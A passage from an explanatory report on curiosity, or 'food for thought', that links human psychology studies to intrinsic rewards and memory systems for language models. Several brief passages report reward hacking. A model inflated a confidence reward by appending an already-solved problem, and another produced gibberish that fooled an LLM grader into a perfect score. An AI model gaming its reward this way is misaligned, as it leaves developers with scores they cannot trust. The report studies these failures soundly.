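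Remembering an answer is also a modest gain. Someone can remember that the answer to the mirror question is "front and back" without being able to say what a mirror would do to a clock. The gain in Ten and colleagues' game is closer to what food for thought is supposed to provide, because a player who had worked out a family's rule could predict what its next member would eat.

### Coming back to it later

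In the 1920s, Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina, two students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, interrupted people doing small tasks such as solving puzzles. Zeigarnik found that people later remembered the interrupted tasks better than the ones they had finished. Ovsiankina found that people tended to resume the interrupted tasks. According to *Addictive Features of Social Media/Messenger Platforms and Freemium Games*, several of her participants returned to the tasks after the experiment ended, without being asked.

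Zeigarnik's finding is the more famous of the two, but many later experimenters failed to replicate it, and a 2025 meta-analysis by Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier found no general memory advantage for unfinished tasks. The same analysis did support Ovsiankina's finding that people tend to resume them. However, *Interruption science as a research field* cites research in which people never resumed about a quarter of the activities interrupted in everyday life.

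People can keep returning to something without finding it interesting. *Ovsiankina's Great Relief* describes research in which tasks left unfinished on Friday made it harder for people to recover over the weekend. A person who lies awake over an unanswered email keeps returning to it without being asked, but nobody would call the email food for thought. One difference is that she usually learns nothing new by continuing to worry.

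Leaving a problem alone for a while can help people solve it, which psychologists call the incubation effect. In a typical experiment, one group works on a problem without a break, while another spends the same total time on it but does something else partway through. Some experiments have found an effect and others haven't. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had a break would beat a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no benefit. Breaks helped most with tasks that call for many different ideas, such as listing uses for a brick. Liu, Li and colleagues combined 52 studies of creative tasks in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (2024) and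 found a somewhat larger average benefit of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.53.

Incubation therefore looks real but small. The break may give people time to forget a wrong approach, rather than time for the mind to keep working on the problem in the background. Liu and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether people had seen misleading cues, which fits this explanation. A related claim, that people make better complex decisions after being distracted than after thinking carefully, failed a large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015. If forgetting is enough to explain incubation, people needn't have thought about the problem during the break, so solving it more easily afterwards is weak evidence that they did.

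### People who would rather not think

People differ in how much they like thinking. In 1982, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published a questionnaire to measure need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Someone with a low score may be able to work through the mirror question but not want to. Such a person probably still has food for thought, but less often or about fewer things, and any description of the human capacity has to allow for that.

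In *Just think* (2014), Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues asked people to sit alone for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or anything to write with, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. The 146 participants in the first six studies rated their enjoyment at 5.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. In another study, 15 people who just thought gave an average of 3.2, while 15 who could read, listen to music or browse the web gave 6.9. In the best-known experiment, people could press a button to give themselves an electric shock. Among those who had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once during the 15 minutes.

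The commentary *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014) challenged the conclusion that people find thinking unpleasant. An average of 5.1 is just above the midpoint of the scale, which looks more like indifference than dislike. The participants also had no particular question to think about. Wilson and colleagues had some people plan their topics in advance, which made practically no difference (4.97 against 4.94), but these were topics for daydreaming, such as a summer holiday, with not much to work out. The experiments show that people don't find it very entertaining to sit in an empty room, but they don't show how people would fare there with a good puzzle.

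Later experiments suggest that people also underestimate how enjoyable and engaging thinking will be. *Thinking about thinking* (Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments with a total of 259 students in Japan and the UK. In the first, students predicted how enjoyable and engaging it would be to sit in a room for 20 minutes with nothing to do, and then did it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they predicted 2.7 and afterwards reported 3.3. Students who sat in a dark booth with noise-proof headphones predicted 2.8 and reported 3.7. Pooled across the experiments, the underestimate was large, at 0.87 standard deviations of the difference between prediction and report. Students still rated the experience as only middling, and Hatano and colleagues don't claim that sitting and thinking is great fun.

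They also found that these predictions affected what people chose. When offered two lotteries, 87 percent of students preferred the one that would probably let them read internet news over the one that would probably leave them with their thoughts. Those who then read the news rated the experience 4.0 on average, and those who only thought rated theirs 3.8, a difference that chance could easily explain. People may therefore avoid thinking even when they would find it as engaging as the alternative. A test that relies on choice should let people (or models) try each question before asking which they want to continue with, as Ten and colleagues did with their 15 practice turns per family.

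### The five marks

The studies above suggest five signs that an idea has given somebody food for thought. The list was compiled for this report. Psychologists have studied each sign, but nobody has validated the five together as a test.

| Mark | Definition | Human evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The thinker takes up some ideas for further thought and leaves others | Players in Ten and colleagues' game chose partly by their own learning progress | The choices follow the order of the list, and change when someone shuffles it |
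| Cost | The thinker gives something up in order to go on thinking about the idea | Kang and colleagues' participants spent scarce tokens or waited for answers they were curious about | The thinker drops every idea as soon as continuing has even a small price |
| Return | The thinker comes back to the idea later without being asked | Ovsiankina's participants resumed interrupted tasks | Given time and freedom, the thinker resumes only after a reminder |
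| Gain | The thinking leaves the thinker better able to understand or predict something | Players who mastered a family could predict what its members would eat | The thinker does no better on related questions than someone who spent the time on something else |
| Satiation | The pull fades once there is little more to be gained | Poli and colleagues' participants were less likely to stay where they were making less progress | The thinker goes on just as long with random material as with material that has a pattern |

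No single mark is enough to show that something is food for thought. Worry about the unanswered email and a gambler's attachment to a slot machine both have selection, cost and return, but neither brings much gain or fades when there is nothing left to learn. Looking up a train time brings a gain and immediate satiation, but the traveller never thinks of it again. The broken model from earlier, stuck in a loop, goes on at length about one thing but learns nothing from it and doesn't stop when there is nothing more to find.

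The marks also don't show whether the thinking is "for its own sake". An accountant puzzling over a client's books may show all five because the client is paying her. The test has to rule this out by making sure that nothing outside the thinking depends on which idea the thinker pursues. Ten and colleagues did this by paying each player a flat one dollar, although the players with a test ahead of them had another reason to learn.

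The list omits enjoyment because enjoyment is part of the experience, while the marks describe the capacity. Hatano and colleagues' students also found thinking only moderately enjoyable. A person could be irritated by the mirror question all week and eventually work it out without enjoying any of it.

The observations in the last column count against the capacity only if they recur across many ideas and the thinker has had a fair chance to do otherwise. What counts as a fair chance, and how often a mark should appear, depends on how ordinary people do on the same test. For example, many of Ten and colleagues' players spent so long guessing what the random monsters ate that they would have failed a strict version of satiation.

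## Stating the capacity as a reward for thinking

Karpathy's translation leaves a blank where the reward function should be. The existing candidates for filling it disagree about which ideas deserve more thought, and even a very small example brings out the disagreement.

### Four formulas

Suppose a thinker reads a passage with the next word hidden, and gives the true word a probability *p*. The prediction error is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. If the thinker gave the word a probability of 1/2, the error is 1 bit, and if it gave 1/256, the error is 8 bits. The simplest intrinsic reward is this error itself:

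prediction error = −log₂ p(word)

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces this reward back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The reward leads a learner to explore whatever it predicts badly, which is often a good place to find something new.

Learning progress, which Schmidhuber introduced in the same year, rewards the fall in the error:

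learning progress = error before thinking − error after thinking

His later idea of compression progress applies the subtraction to everything the learner has stored. A word with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to write down in the best code, so a learner that predicts better can also store its past in less space:

compression progress = bits needed to store all past data before thinking − bits needed after

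The two rewards differ when an insight also helps explain things outside the passage. Someone who works out that a mirror reverses front and back, not left and right, can also explain why the lettering on the front of an ambulance is backwards and why the slogans on her own shirts looked backwards in the mirror. If the insight saves 2 bits on the passage and 1 bit on each of ten old memories, learning progress on the passage is 2 bits and compression progress is 12 bits.

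Information gain measures a change in belief. If the thinker assigns a probability to each hypothesis *h* about how something works, then

information gain = Σ P_after(h) × log₂ [P_after(h) / P_before(h)]

A thinker who goes from 50–50 between two explanations to 90–10 gains about 0.53 bits of information. Elmoznino and colleagues treat this information gain as the ideal reward for exploring, but calculating it requires an explicit set of hypotheses and usually more arithmetic than is feasible.

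### Three passages and a noisy television

Take three passages, each with its next word or number hidden. One is a list of random numbers from 0 to 255, one is a nursery rhyme, and one is a paragraph in a simple cipher. The thinker predicts the hidden item, thinks for a while, and predicts again. (A real experiment would average over many hidden items, because a single guess can be lucky.)

| Passage | Error before | Error after | Learning progress |
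|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Nursery rhyme | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cipher | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A reward based on prediction error is highest for the random numbers, although no amount of thinking could help predict them. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because an agent rewarded for surprise will keep watching a television that shows static. A reward based on learning progress is zero for both the random numbers and the rhyme, and 2 bits for the cipher.

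Elmoznino and colleagues used Mastermind to demonstrate the problem. In this game, a player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and learns how many pegs were right. They trained programs to choose guesses using only a curiosity reward. In the ordinary game, a program rewarded for prediction error did about as well as one trained directly to find the code. They then changed the game so that it replaced one particular colour with a random colour before scoring the guess. The program rewarded for prediction error now did worse than random guessing, while programs rewarded for versions of learning progress still did well.

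If the thinker keeps working on the cipher, its error might fall from 5 bits to 3, then to 2.4, then to 2.3. The rewards for the three rounds of thought are then 2, 0.6 and 0.1 bits. The reward shrinks as the thinker runs out of things to find, so the formula produces satiation without a separate rule for boredom. Rewarding prediction error itself would not produce satiation, because the cipher's remaining error of 2.3 bits is still more than the rhyme's 1 bit, and the thinker would prefer the cipher indefinitely.

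Thinking also takes effort. If we subtract 0.5 bits from each round's reward to account for that effort, the first two rounds are still worthwhile but the third isn't. A thinker interrupted after the first round therefore has a reason to come back, but one interrupted after the second doesn't. This roughly matches how Ovsiankina's participants tended to resume unfinished tasks but not finished ones. Of the five marks, selection, gain and satiation follow directly from learning progress. Cost also requires thinking to take effort, and return requires the thinker to remember what it left unfinished.

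The hidden word has to stay hidden until the thinker has made the second prediction. Otherwise the thinker could memorise the random number, and its error would fall from 8 bits to 0 even though it had understood nothing.

### Learning without new data

Information gain implies, oddly, that nobody ever learns anything by thinking. The formula assumes an ideal reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion from the available evidence and changes beliefs only when new evidence arrives. Someone lying in the dark wondering about mirrors receives no new evidence, so the information gain is zero.

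People are not ideal reasoners. The number 391 is all the information they need to find its factors, 17 and 23, but most people can't name them without doing some arithmetic. Afterwards they can predict something they couldn't predict before, so their learning progress is positive even though they received no new data.

Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) reviews this kind of learning, which includes explaining something to oneself, imagining how a situation would unfold, drawing analogies and reasoning. She says psychologists have neglected it compared with learning from observation. In an earlier interview, *Learning By Thinking*, she likens explaining something to yourself to a scientific thought experiment and mentions Galileo, who imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy things fell faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one, but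 the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone, since together they weigh more. Galileo could find this contradiction in what his contemporaries already believed, without dropping anything.

Lombrozo asks how elements already in the mind can generate new knowledge. She answers that minds have limited resources and face changing goals, so they can't work out every useful representation in advance and have to build some "on demand". A person may know everything relevant about mirrors without having put it in the form needed to answer a particular question. Lombrozo extends this to artificial minds, which can also correct themselves and reach new conclusions by thinking.

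Since thinking takes time, it also matters which thoughts are worth having. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed an answer around 1990, which they called the value of a computation:

value of a computation = expected worth of the choice made after it − expected worth of the choice made now − cost of the computation

A chess player has a safe move worth 10 points and a sacrifice worth either 16 or 0, equally likely as far as she can tell. Without further thought, she plays the safe move and gets 10. If she works out the sacrifice first, half the time she finds that it succeeds and gets 16, and otherwise she plays the safe move and gets 10, for an average of 13. The thinking is worth 3 points, minus the value of the time it takes. Working out the sacrifice, however interesting, would be worth nothing if it could never bring more than 9 points.

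The chess player thinks in order to choose a move, so the reward for thinking depends on how good the choice is. For food for thought, the reward must depend instead on how good the thinker's predictions are. Another round of thinking is then worth the expected reduction in error minus the effort it takes, which is the rule applied to the cipher above. The two rewards favor different thoughts, and most current training uses one like the chess player's.

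### When task reward alone produces thinking

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) examine why training on right answers should make a model think. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An agent in some state chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. They add thought states and thought actions to make a "thought MDP". A thought action changes only the agent's thought state and earns no reward.

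They then prove that the best possible policy in a thought MDP never thinks. If an agent thinks twice and then makes the right move, it could have made the same move immediately and had its reward two steps sooner. With γ = 0.9, the two thoughts reduce a reward of 1 to 0.81.

Thinking can still appear during training because the agent doesn't start with the best policy. In one illustration, an agent stands in a row of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Under its initial policy, it walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to switch thought states and then walk. After four rounds, it walks directly when it is near the goal but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten, it has learned the right move for every square and no longer thinks.

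An improvement step selects a thought only if

γ × v(world state, new thought state) > value of every ordinary action available now

where *v* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect under its current policy. So the agent must already be able to act better than it currently does, and a thought must be able to bring out that better behaviour. The gain also has to make up for the delay. The agent stops thinking when another thought would no longer improve its prospects by enough, which makes this a close relative of the value of a computation.

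Pretrained language models seem to meet the condition, because they have learned many ways of continuing a text, some more careful than others. Hanna and Corrado gave 11 models sums of five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 5 percent right when asked directly and 96 percent when the prompt included the partial sums. All 11 models improved. However, the researchers supplied the partial sums, which were always correct and left only one addition to do. The experiment shows that good intermediate steps help these models, but not that the models would have written those steps themselves.

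In another experiment, Hanna and Corrado pretrained a small network to walk to either of two corners of a grid, each associated with its own signal. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The network could produce the signals itself, and it learned to produce one, walk to the matching corner, then do the same with the other. Networks without the pretraining never learned the task. A pretrained network that couldn't produce the signals learned much more slowly.

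This kind of thinking is instrumental, since a thought is valuable only for the reward it later leads to. If answering the mirror question leads to no reward, thinking about it is worth less than doing anything that earns one. A model trained this way is like the accountant who puzzles over her client's books because she is paid to.

A trained model may do more than its reward favours. The proof that the best policy never thinks assumes that the agent can store the right action for every situation. Hanna and Corrado suggest that an agent that can store less may keep benefiting from thinking, and no language model can store the answer to every possible prompt. Once training has produced a habit of working through hard questions, the habit might also carry over to unrewarded questions.

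### What recent training rewards pay for

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models with rewards computed partly or wholly from the models' own predictions. They mostly wanted to improve mathematics scores or train without answer keys, and some of them call the result curiosity.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, add a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable. It is the average surprisal of the answer's tokens, the quantity behind the measure known as perplexity:

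bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, *r* is the reward for correctness, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of *r* so that the model can't gain by writing strange nonsense. The number α scales the bonus, and ω reduces it as training progresses. The bonus favours unusual answers among the correct ones, while training discourages wrong answers most strongly when the model is confident in them. With the bonus, a small Qwen model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 50.6.

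The improvement depended on later removing the bonus. When Dai and colleagues kept ω constant, the average stayed at 48.2. The best schedule kept the bonus high early and then removed it abruptly. The researchers therefore decide when the bonus ends, whether or not the model has more to learn. The bonus also rewards unusual answers to questions that someone else has chosen, which is quite different from rewarding an interest in the questions.

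Their other bonus uses a critic, which learns to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. They trained up to 16 critics on different samples of the data and rewarded the model for answers on which their estimates differed. These differences shrank as training went on and similar answers came up again, so this bonus behaves a little more like satiation. With 16 critics, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6.

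Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, pay for nearly the opposite. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model only for its confidence:

confidence = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

U is the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how far the model's distribution *p* is from it. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters went from 54 to 61 percent on a set of competition problems without seeing any correct answers, compared with 64 percent for the same model trained with answers. It also improved from 9 to 15 percent on a programming benchmark. Training on the mathematics answers did not improve the score on that benchmark.

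However, a model can easily raise its confidence without improving its answers. When Zhao and colleagues computed confidence with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training learned to end its answer with an extra problem that was already solved. This raised its average confidence, but its accuracy collapsed. Computing confidence with the current version of the model prevented this in their experiments.

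*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general limit. It proves that rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer makes that answer steadily more likely, and it extends the analysis to confidence rewards. Suppose 60 percent of a model's attempts at a problem end in the same answer, and each round of training doubles the odds of that answer. The share rises to 75 percent, then 86, then 92, whether or not the answer is right. When the researchers trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only 3.

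In longer training runs, all five of the rewards He and colleagues tested first raised accuracy and then lowered it. Zhao and colleagues' confidence measure was among the slowest to lower it. Rewards based on entropy, another measure of uncertainty, taught the model to repeat itself, which made it very sure of the next token, much like the broken model stuck in a loop described earlier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also warns that training on confidence can make it less and less related to correctness.

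A confidence reward would probably be higher for the nursery rhyme than for the cipher. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) expresses four such rewards as one general formula, which averages a measure of confidence over the tokens of an answer. The formula makes no before-and-after comparison, so it can't distinguish an answer that taught the model something from one the model could have given anyway.

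Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, do subtract before from after. Their method, whose name stands for reinforcement learning pre-training, has a model write a short chain of thought in the middle of an ordinary document and then predict the next token:

reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p(next token | text so far)

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't see the thought. Otherwise, the reward is the same as learning progress, so a thought that reduced the error on the cipher from 5 bits to 3 would receive a reward of 2 bits. On a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, a small Qwen model averaged 36.0 after training with this reward, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same text.

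The subtraction makes a large difference. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) also has a model think before it predicts the next token, but gives a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it isn't. If the model samples its prediction, its average reward is 1/2 for the rhyme, 1/8 for the cipher even after thinking, and 1/256 for the random numbers, so the rhyme gets the highest reward although thinking didn't help predict it.

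None of these methods lets the model choose what to think about. Some systems that He and colleagues describe come closer, because one model (the setter) writes problems for another (the solver). R-Zero rewards the setter for problems on which the solver is about 50 percent confident. This resembles Kang's finding that people are most curious when they are neither sure nor ignorant. But a question about a coin toss would keep the solver at 50 percent forever, so a milder form of the noisy television problem could return. CPMobius avoids this by rewarding a "coach" according to changes in a "player's" performance.

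| Reward | What it pays for | Marks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity bonus (Dai and colleagues) | Answers the model finds improbable | Selection, cost, return and gain; satiation only by timetable |
| Critic disagreement (Dai and colleagues) | Answers whose worth is uncertain | Selection, cost and return; gain only indirectly |
| Confidence (Zhao and colleagues) | Answers the model is sure of | All five |
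| Useful thoughts (Hatamizadeh and colleagues) | Thoughts that improve the next prediction | Selection, cost and return |
| Middling difficulty (R-Zero) | Problems the solver is unsure about | Cost, return and gain; satiation only once the solver is confident |
| A partner's progress (CPMobius) | Tasks that change another model's performance | Cost and return |

"Selection" in the table means selection among questions, since all reinforcement learning selects among answers. Every row lacks "return" because these methods score each attempt separately, so the model has nothing to come back to. Every row also lacks "cost" because the model doesn't give up one question to think about another.

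### Curiosity within the context window

Measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation if each measurement after learning requires another round of training. Learning within the context window could avoid this, since a researcher can compare a model's predictions with and without an observation in the context. Elmoznino and colleagues investigated whether this comparison can stand in for information gain. They trained small sequence models for each task, froze them, and trained a separate program to choose what to observe.

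They proved that the comparison doesn't work in general, because an observation can improve later predictions without teaching anything lasting. Knowing that it is raining at noon helps predict rain at one o'clock, but it may teach nothing about the climate. A reward based on better predictions would count both this temporary help and lasting learning. No reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment of this kind.

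It does work when the trials are independent once the hidden rule is fixed. In Mastermind, the response to a guess depends on the secret code and the guess, and not on the previous response. Any help that one response gives in predicting another must therefore come through the code. Under this condition, Elmoznino and colleagues' preferred reward adds up how much one observation improves all later predictions:

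reward = Σ over later observations of [log p(observation | full history) − log p(observation | history with this one hidden)]

The new reward's average is never more than the true information gain, and approaches it as the sequence of later observations gets longer. In one test, a program had to work out an unknown surface by measuring it at points of its choice, and some regions gave much noisier measurements than others. With the new reward, the program learned as much about the surface as one trained directly on the task. With a reward for prediction error, it did worse than a program that measured at random, because it tended to measure in the noisy regions.

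Ordinary text doesn't meet the condition, since each sentence depends heavily on the one before. A character's name in one line makes the same name more likely in the next without teaching the reader much about people. The monster game that Ten and colleagues used is a better fit, because the family's rule and the monster's features determine what each monster eats, regardless of what the last one ate. The mathematics also assumes that the model updates its beliefs perfectly, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that large language models are often poorly calibrated in this respect. Their result concerns choosing new observations, and a model that updated perfectly would gain nothing from thinking over old ones.

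### A reward in training or a sense of value in use

All these formulas describe a reward, but something else could fill Karpathy's blank. In reinforcement learning, *value* means the total reward that an agent can expect from a given point onwards:

value = expected [r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …]

A chess program rewarded only at the end of each game can learn to estimate how promising a position is during play. If a language model learned to sense which questions are worth more thought, that sense could guide its choices after training, much as hunger guides eating.

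Learning progress can't guide such a choice directly, because nobody knows how much progress they will make until they have made it, so a thinker seeing the cipher for the first time has to estimate it. If each round of thought subtracts 0.5 bits, the best plan for the cipher is to stop after two rounds, for a total of (2 − 0.5) + (0.6 − 0.5) = 1.6 bits, ignoring the discount. The best plan for the random numbers is not to start, for a total of 0. A thinker with good estimates would pick the cipher straight away. One with poorer estimates might mistake the random numbers for another cipher and give up after a round or two.

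Training with a curiosity reward doesn't guarantee that the finished model can sense what a question is worth. Dai and colleagues' bonus was gone by the end of training, and developers normally discard the critic before they release a model. A model trained only on right answers might acquire this sense anyway, as Gwern's conjecture about curiosity suggests. Developers therefore have to run experiments on the finished model to find out whether it has this sense, rather than rely on the reward function in the training code.

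## Looking for a counterpart in current systems

We can answer some questions from a system's design before running any experiments. A model that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next can't return to a question from an earlier one, so testing it for return would be a waste of time. It makes sense to first work out which of the five marks (selection, cost, return, gain and satiation) each part of the system could supply.

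### The parts of a current system

In his October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called the knowledge in a model's weights a "hazy recollection" of its training text. Patel had just given figures for Meta's Llama 3. The version with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token. In the context window, the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the context window to a person's working memory.

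The weights might contain a learned sense of which questions are worth thinking about, which would supply selection and perhaps satiation. The context window can supply gain while the model is in use, which the weights can't do because they stay fixed. It also lets the model return to a question later in the same text, until the session ends.

Chain of thought lets a model work on an idea at length. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, compares a language model to inner speech, the silent self-talk that accompanies much human thought. Lev Vygotsky thought that young children talk to themselves to direct their attention and keep to a plan, as when a child recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying her shoes, whereas the psychologist Jean Piaget regarded the habit as an immature attempt at conversation. Buckner suggests that a language model could play the role Vygotsky described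 inside a larger system whose other parts provide what a bare model lacks, such as lasting goals and memories of earlier sessions. A bare model will reply angrily to an insult, but it retains nothing of the quarrel if someone deletes the insult from the prompt.

Programs that select among a model's thoughts already exist. Buckner describes Tree of Thoughts, which has a model write several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the best. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, GPT-4 alone solved 7.3 percent of the puzzles and GPT-4 with this program solved 74 percent. However, the program selects thoughts because they may lead to 24, and it has no way of preferring one puzzle to another.

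| Part | Marks it could supply | What it can't supply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Selection and satiation, if training has left a sense of which questions repay thought | Gain during use |
| Context window | Gain, and return within a session | Anything that outlasts the session |
| Chain of thought | Gain, selection among lines of thought, and cost if tokens are scarce | Return after the model has answered |
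| Stored memory | Gain that lasts, and a record of unfinished questions | Return, unless something prompts the model to read the record |
| Processing between sessions | Time in which to return to a question | Selection, if the designers fix the topic |

How much a model gives up by thinking about a question depends on how the developer sets up the system. If the model has 10,000 tokens for the whole evening, every token it uses on the mirror question is unavailable for anything else. In an ordinary chat, the user pays for the tokens and the model gives up nothing.

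A system with all five parts could in principle have all five marks. Karpathy's claim is therefore easiest to defend for a bare model. When applied to a complete product, it has to be about how the parts work together.

### Reading a book

In the same interview, Karpathy contrasted a person reading a book with a model training on one. The model picks up some knowledge by predicting each next token. For a person, he said, the book is "a set of prompts for me to do synthetic data generation", or a reason to argue about it at a book club. (Synthetic data is training text that a model has written.) He thinks people acquire the knowledge by working on the material in this way. This is very close to his definition of food for thought, with the reader's thinking as the chain of thought.

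He wanted a stage of training in which the model thinks through what it reads and reconciles it with what it already knows, and he said no equivalent existed. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' training method now comes fairly close, but it rewards a thought only for helping to predict the next token, whereas an argument at a book club may not prove useful for weeks.

A developer could ask a model to write reflections on a book and then train the model on them. Karpathy said that doing this for long makes the model worse because its samples are "silently collapsed". As an example, he said that ChatGPT tells only about three different jokes. Similarly, any single reflection on a chapter looks reasonable, but ten reflections on it will all be the same.

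A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a thinker has *k* equally likely thoughts about a chapter and reflects on it *n* times, the expected number of different thoughts is

k × [1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ]

With *k* = 3, ten reflections produce about 3 different thoughts, and so do a hundred. With *k* = 1,000, ten reflections produce about 10 and a hundred produce about 95. The thinker with *k* = 3 soon gains nothing by continuing, even if there is much more to think about in the chapter.

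Karpathy was giving his impression of 2025 models, not reporting a measurement. But Kellogg (2025) reported a similar finding in *Does AI Get Bored?*. Models with a large token budget and no task often fell into a state he calls "collapse". Karpathy suspected that developers had done little about the sameness because most paid work doesn't need variety. He also said that people collapse over their lives, revisiting the same thoughts, and that talking to others helps.

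Some repetition is consistent with food for thought. A model that picks the same question on ten occasions may have a stable interest in it, which would be evidence of selection. Gain is limited, though, if the model has the same thought about the question every time.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern proposed a way for a language model to think when nobody has asked it anything. People have ideas in the shower or on a walk, often about something they haven't considered for years, whereas a language model runs only when it receives a prompt. Gwern suggests that the brain may combine memories in the background and bring the interesting results to consciousness. Whether or not it does, the procedure is easy to program.

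The program draws two items at random from a store of notes. For example, one might be that a printer's metal type is a mirror image of the page, and the other that most people read mirror writing slowly. A language model then looks for a connection that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a research question. It might suggest that people who set type by hand should read mirror writing faster than other people. In response to a second prompt, a model acts as a critic and scores the suggestion from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. If the scores are high enough, the program adds the suggestion to the store, where it can be drawn later. The program then draws two more items.

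The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to have, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to make. Most pairs of notes lead nowhere, and a store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 of them. Each new note adds at least another 1,000. Gwern guesses that this "daydreaming tax" could make a system up to 20 times as expensive to run, a price few ordinary users would pay for an occasional insight.

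The loop meets some of the requirements for food for thought. It produces thoughts that no user requested, and the critic keeps some and discards others. However, the program chooses what to think about at random, and the critic selects only after the thinking is done. A promising but unfinished idea is no more likely to come up again than a dull one, so the loop lacks the kind of return that Ovsiankina's participants showed. It also lacks satiation, since Gwern wants it to recheck old pairs in case new knowledge has made them interesting. A version that chose pairs by expected progress would come considerably closer to food for thought.

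The critic may also give high scores to nonsense. Karpathy told Patel about a model whose training reward came from another language model that graded its solutions to maths problems. When the rewards suddenly became perfect, the solutions turned out to begin sensibly and then trail off into "dhdhdhdh", which was new to the grader and happened to score 100 percent. Gwern's loop doesn't have to train on its critic's scores, but it keeps and builds on whatever the critic scores highly. Gwern raises this danger and wonders whether ideas would need an outside check before the program stores them.

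### Thinking between sessions

Several developers have built systems that process text while no user is waiting, mostly to save time and money. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) split mathematics problems into a background and a question. The model first received the background, with instructions to infer whatever might be useful later, and then received the question.

In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Before seeing the question, a thinker can work out that Bob can force a win whenever the number of counters leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win, and a thinker who has already found the rule only has to count them.

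With this preparation, models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on school problems and 18 percent on competition problems. When ten questions shared a background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. But o1 benefited little, and on the school problems, models that could think for a long time after seeing the question did slightly better without the preparation. Five parallel rounds of preparation generally worked better than ten, possibly because the extra rounds were repetitive or because the longer prompt was distracting.

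Preparation also helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. Preparing for predictable questions makes sense for a product, but it is a poor model of curiosity, because the mirror question interests people who have no reason to expect anyone to ask them about it.

ChatGPT now processes old conversations in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the first version of its memory, from April 2024, wrote a note mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that went through past chats. The June 2026 version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI evaluates it on whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. According to The Context's *ChatGPT's Dreaming moves context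 engineering into the product default* (2026), OpenAI reports a roughly fivefold reduction in computation.

Anthropic announced a feature with the same name on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The feature reviews Claude agents' past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and successful ways of working, and reorganises the agents' stored notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Harvey, a legal software company, saw its agents' completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. For a sixfold rise to be possible, the original rate can't have been above about 17 percent, and Anthropic doesn't describe a control group, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reviewing.

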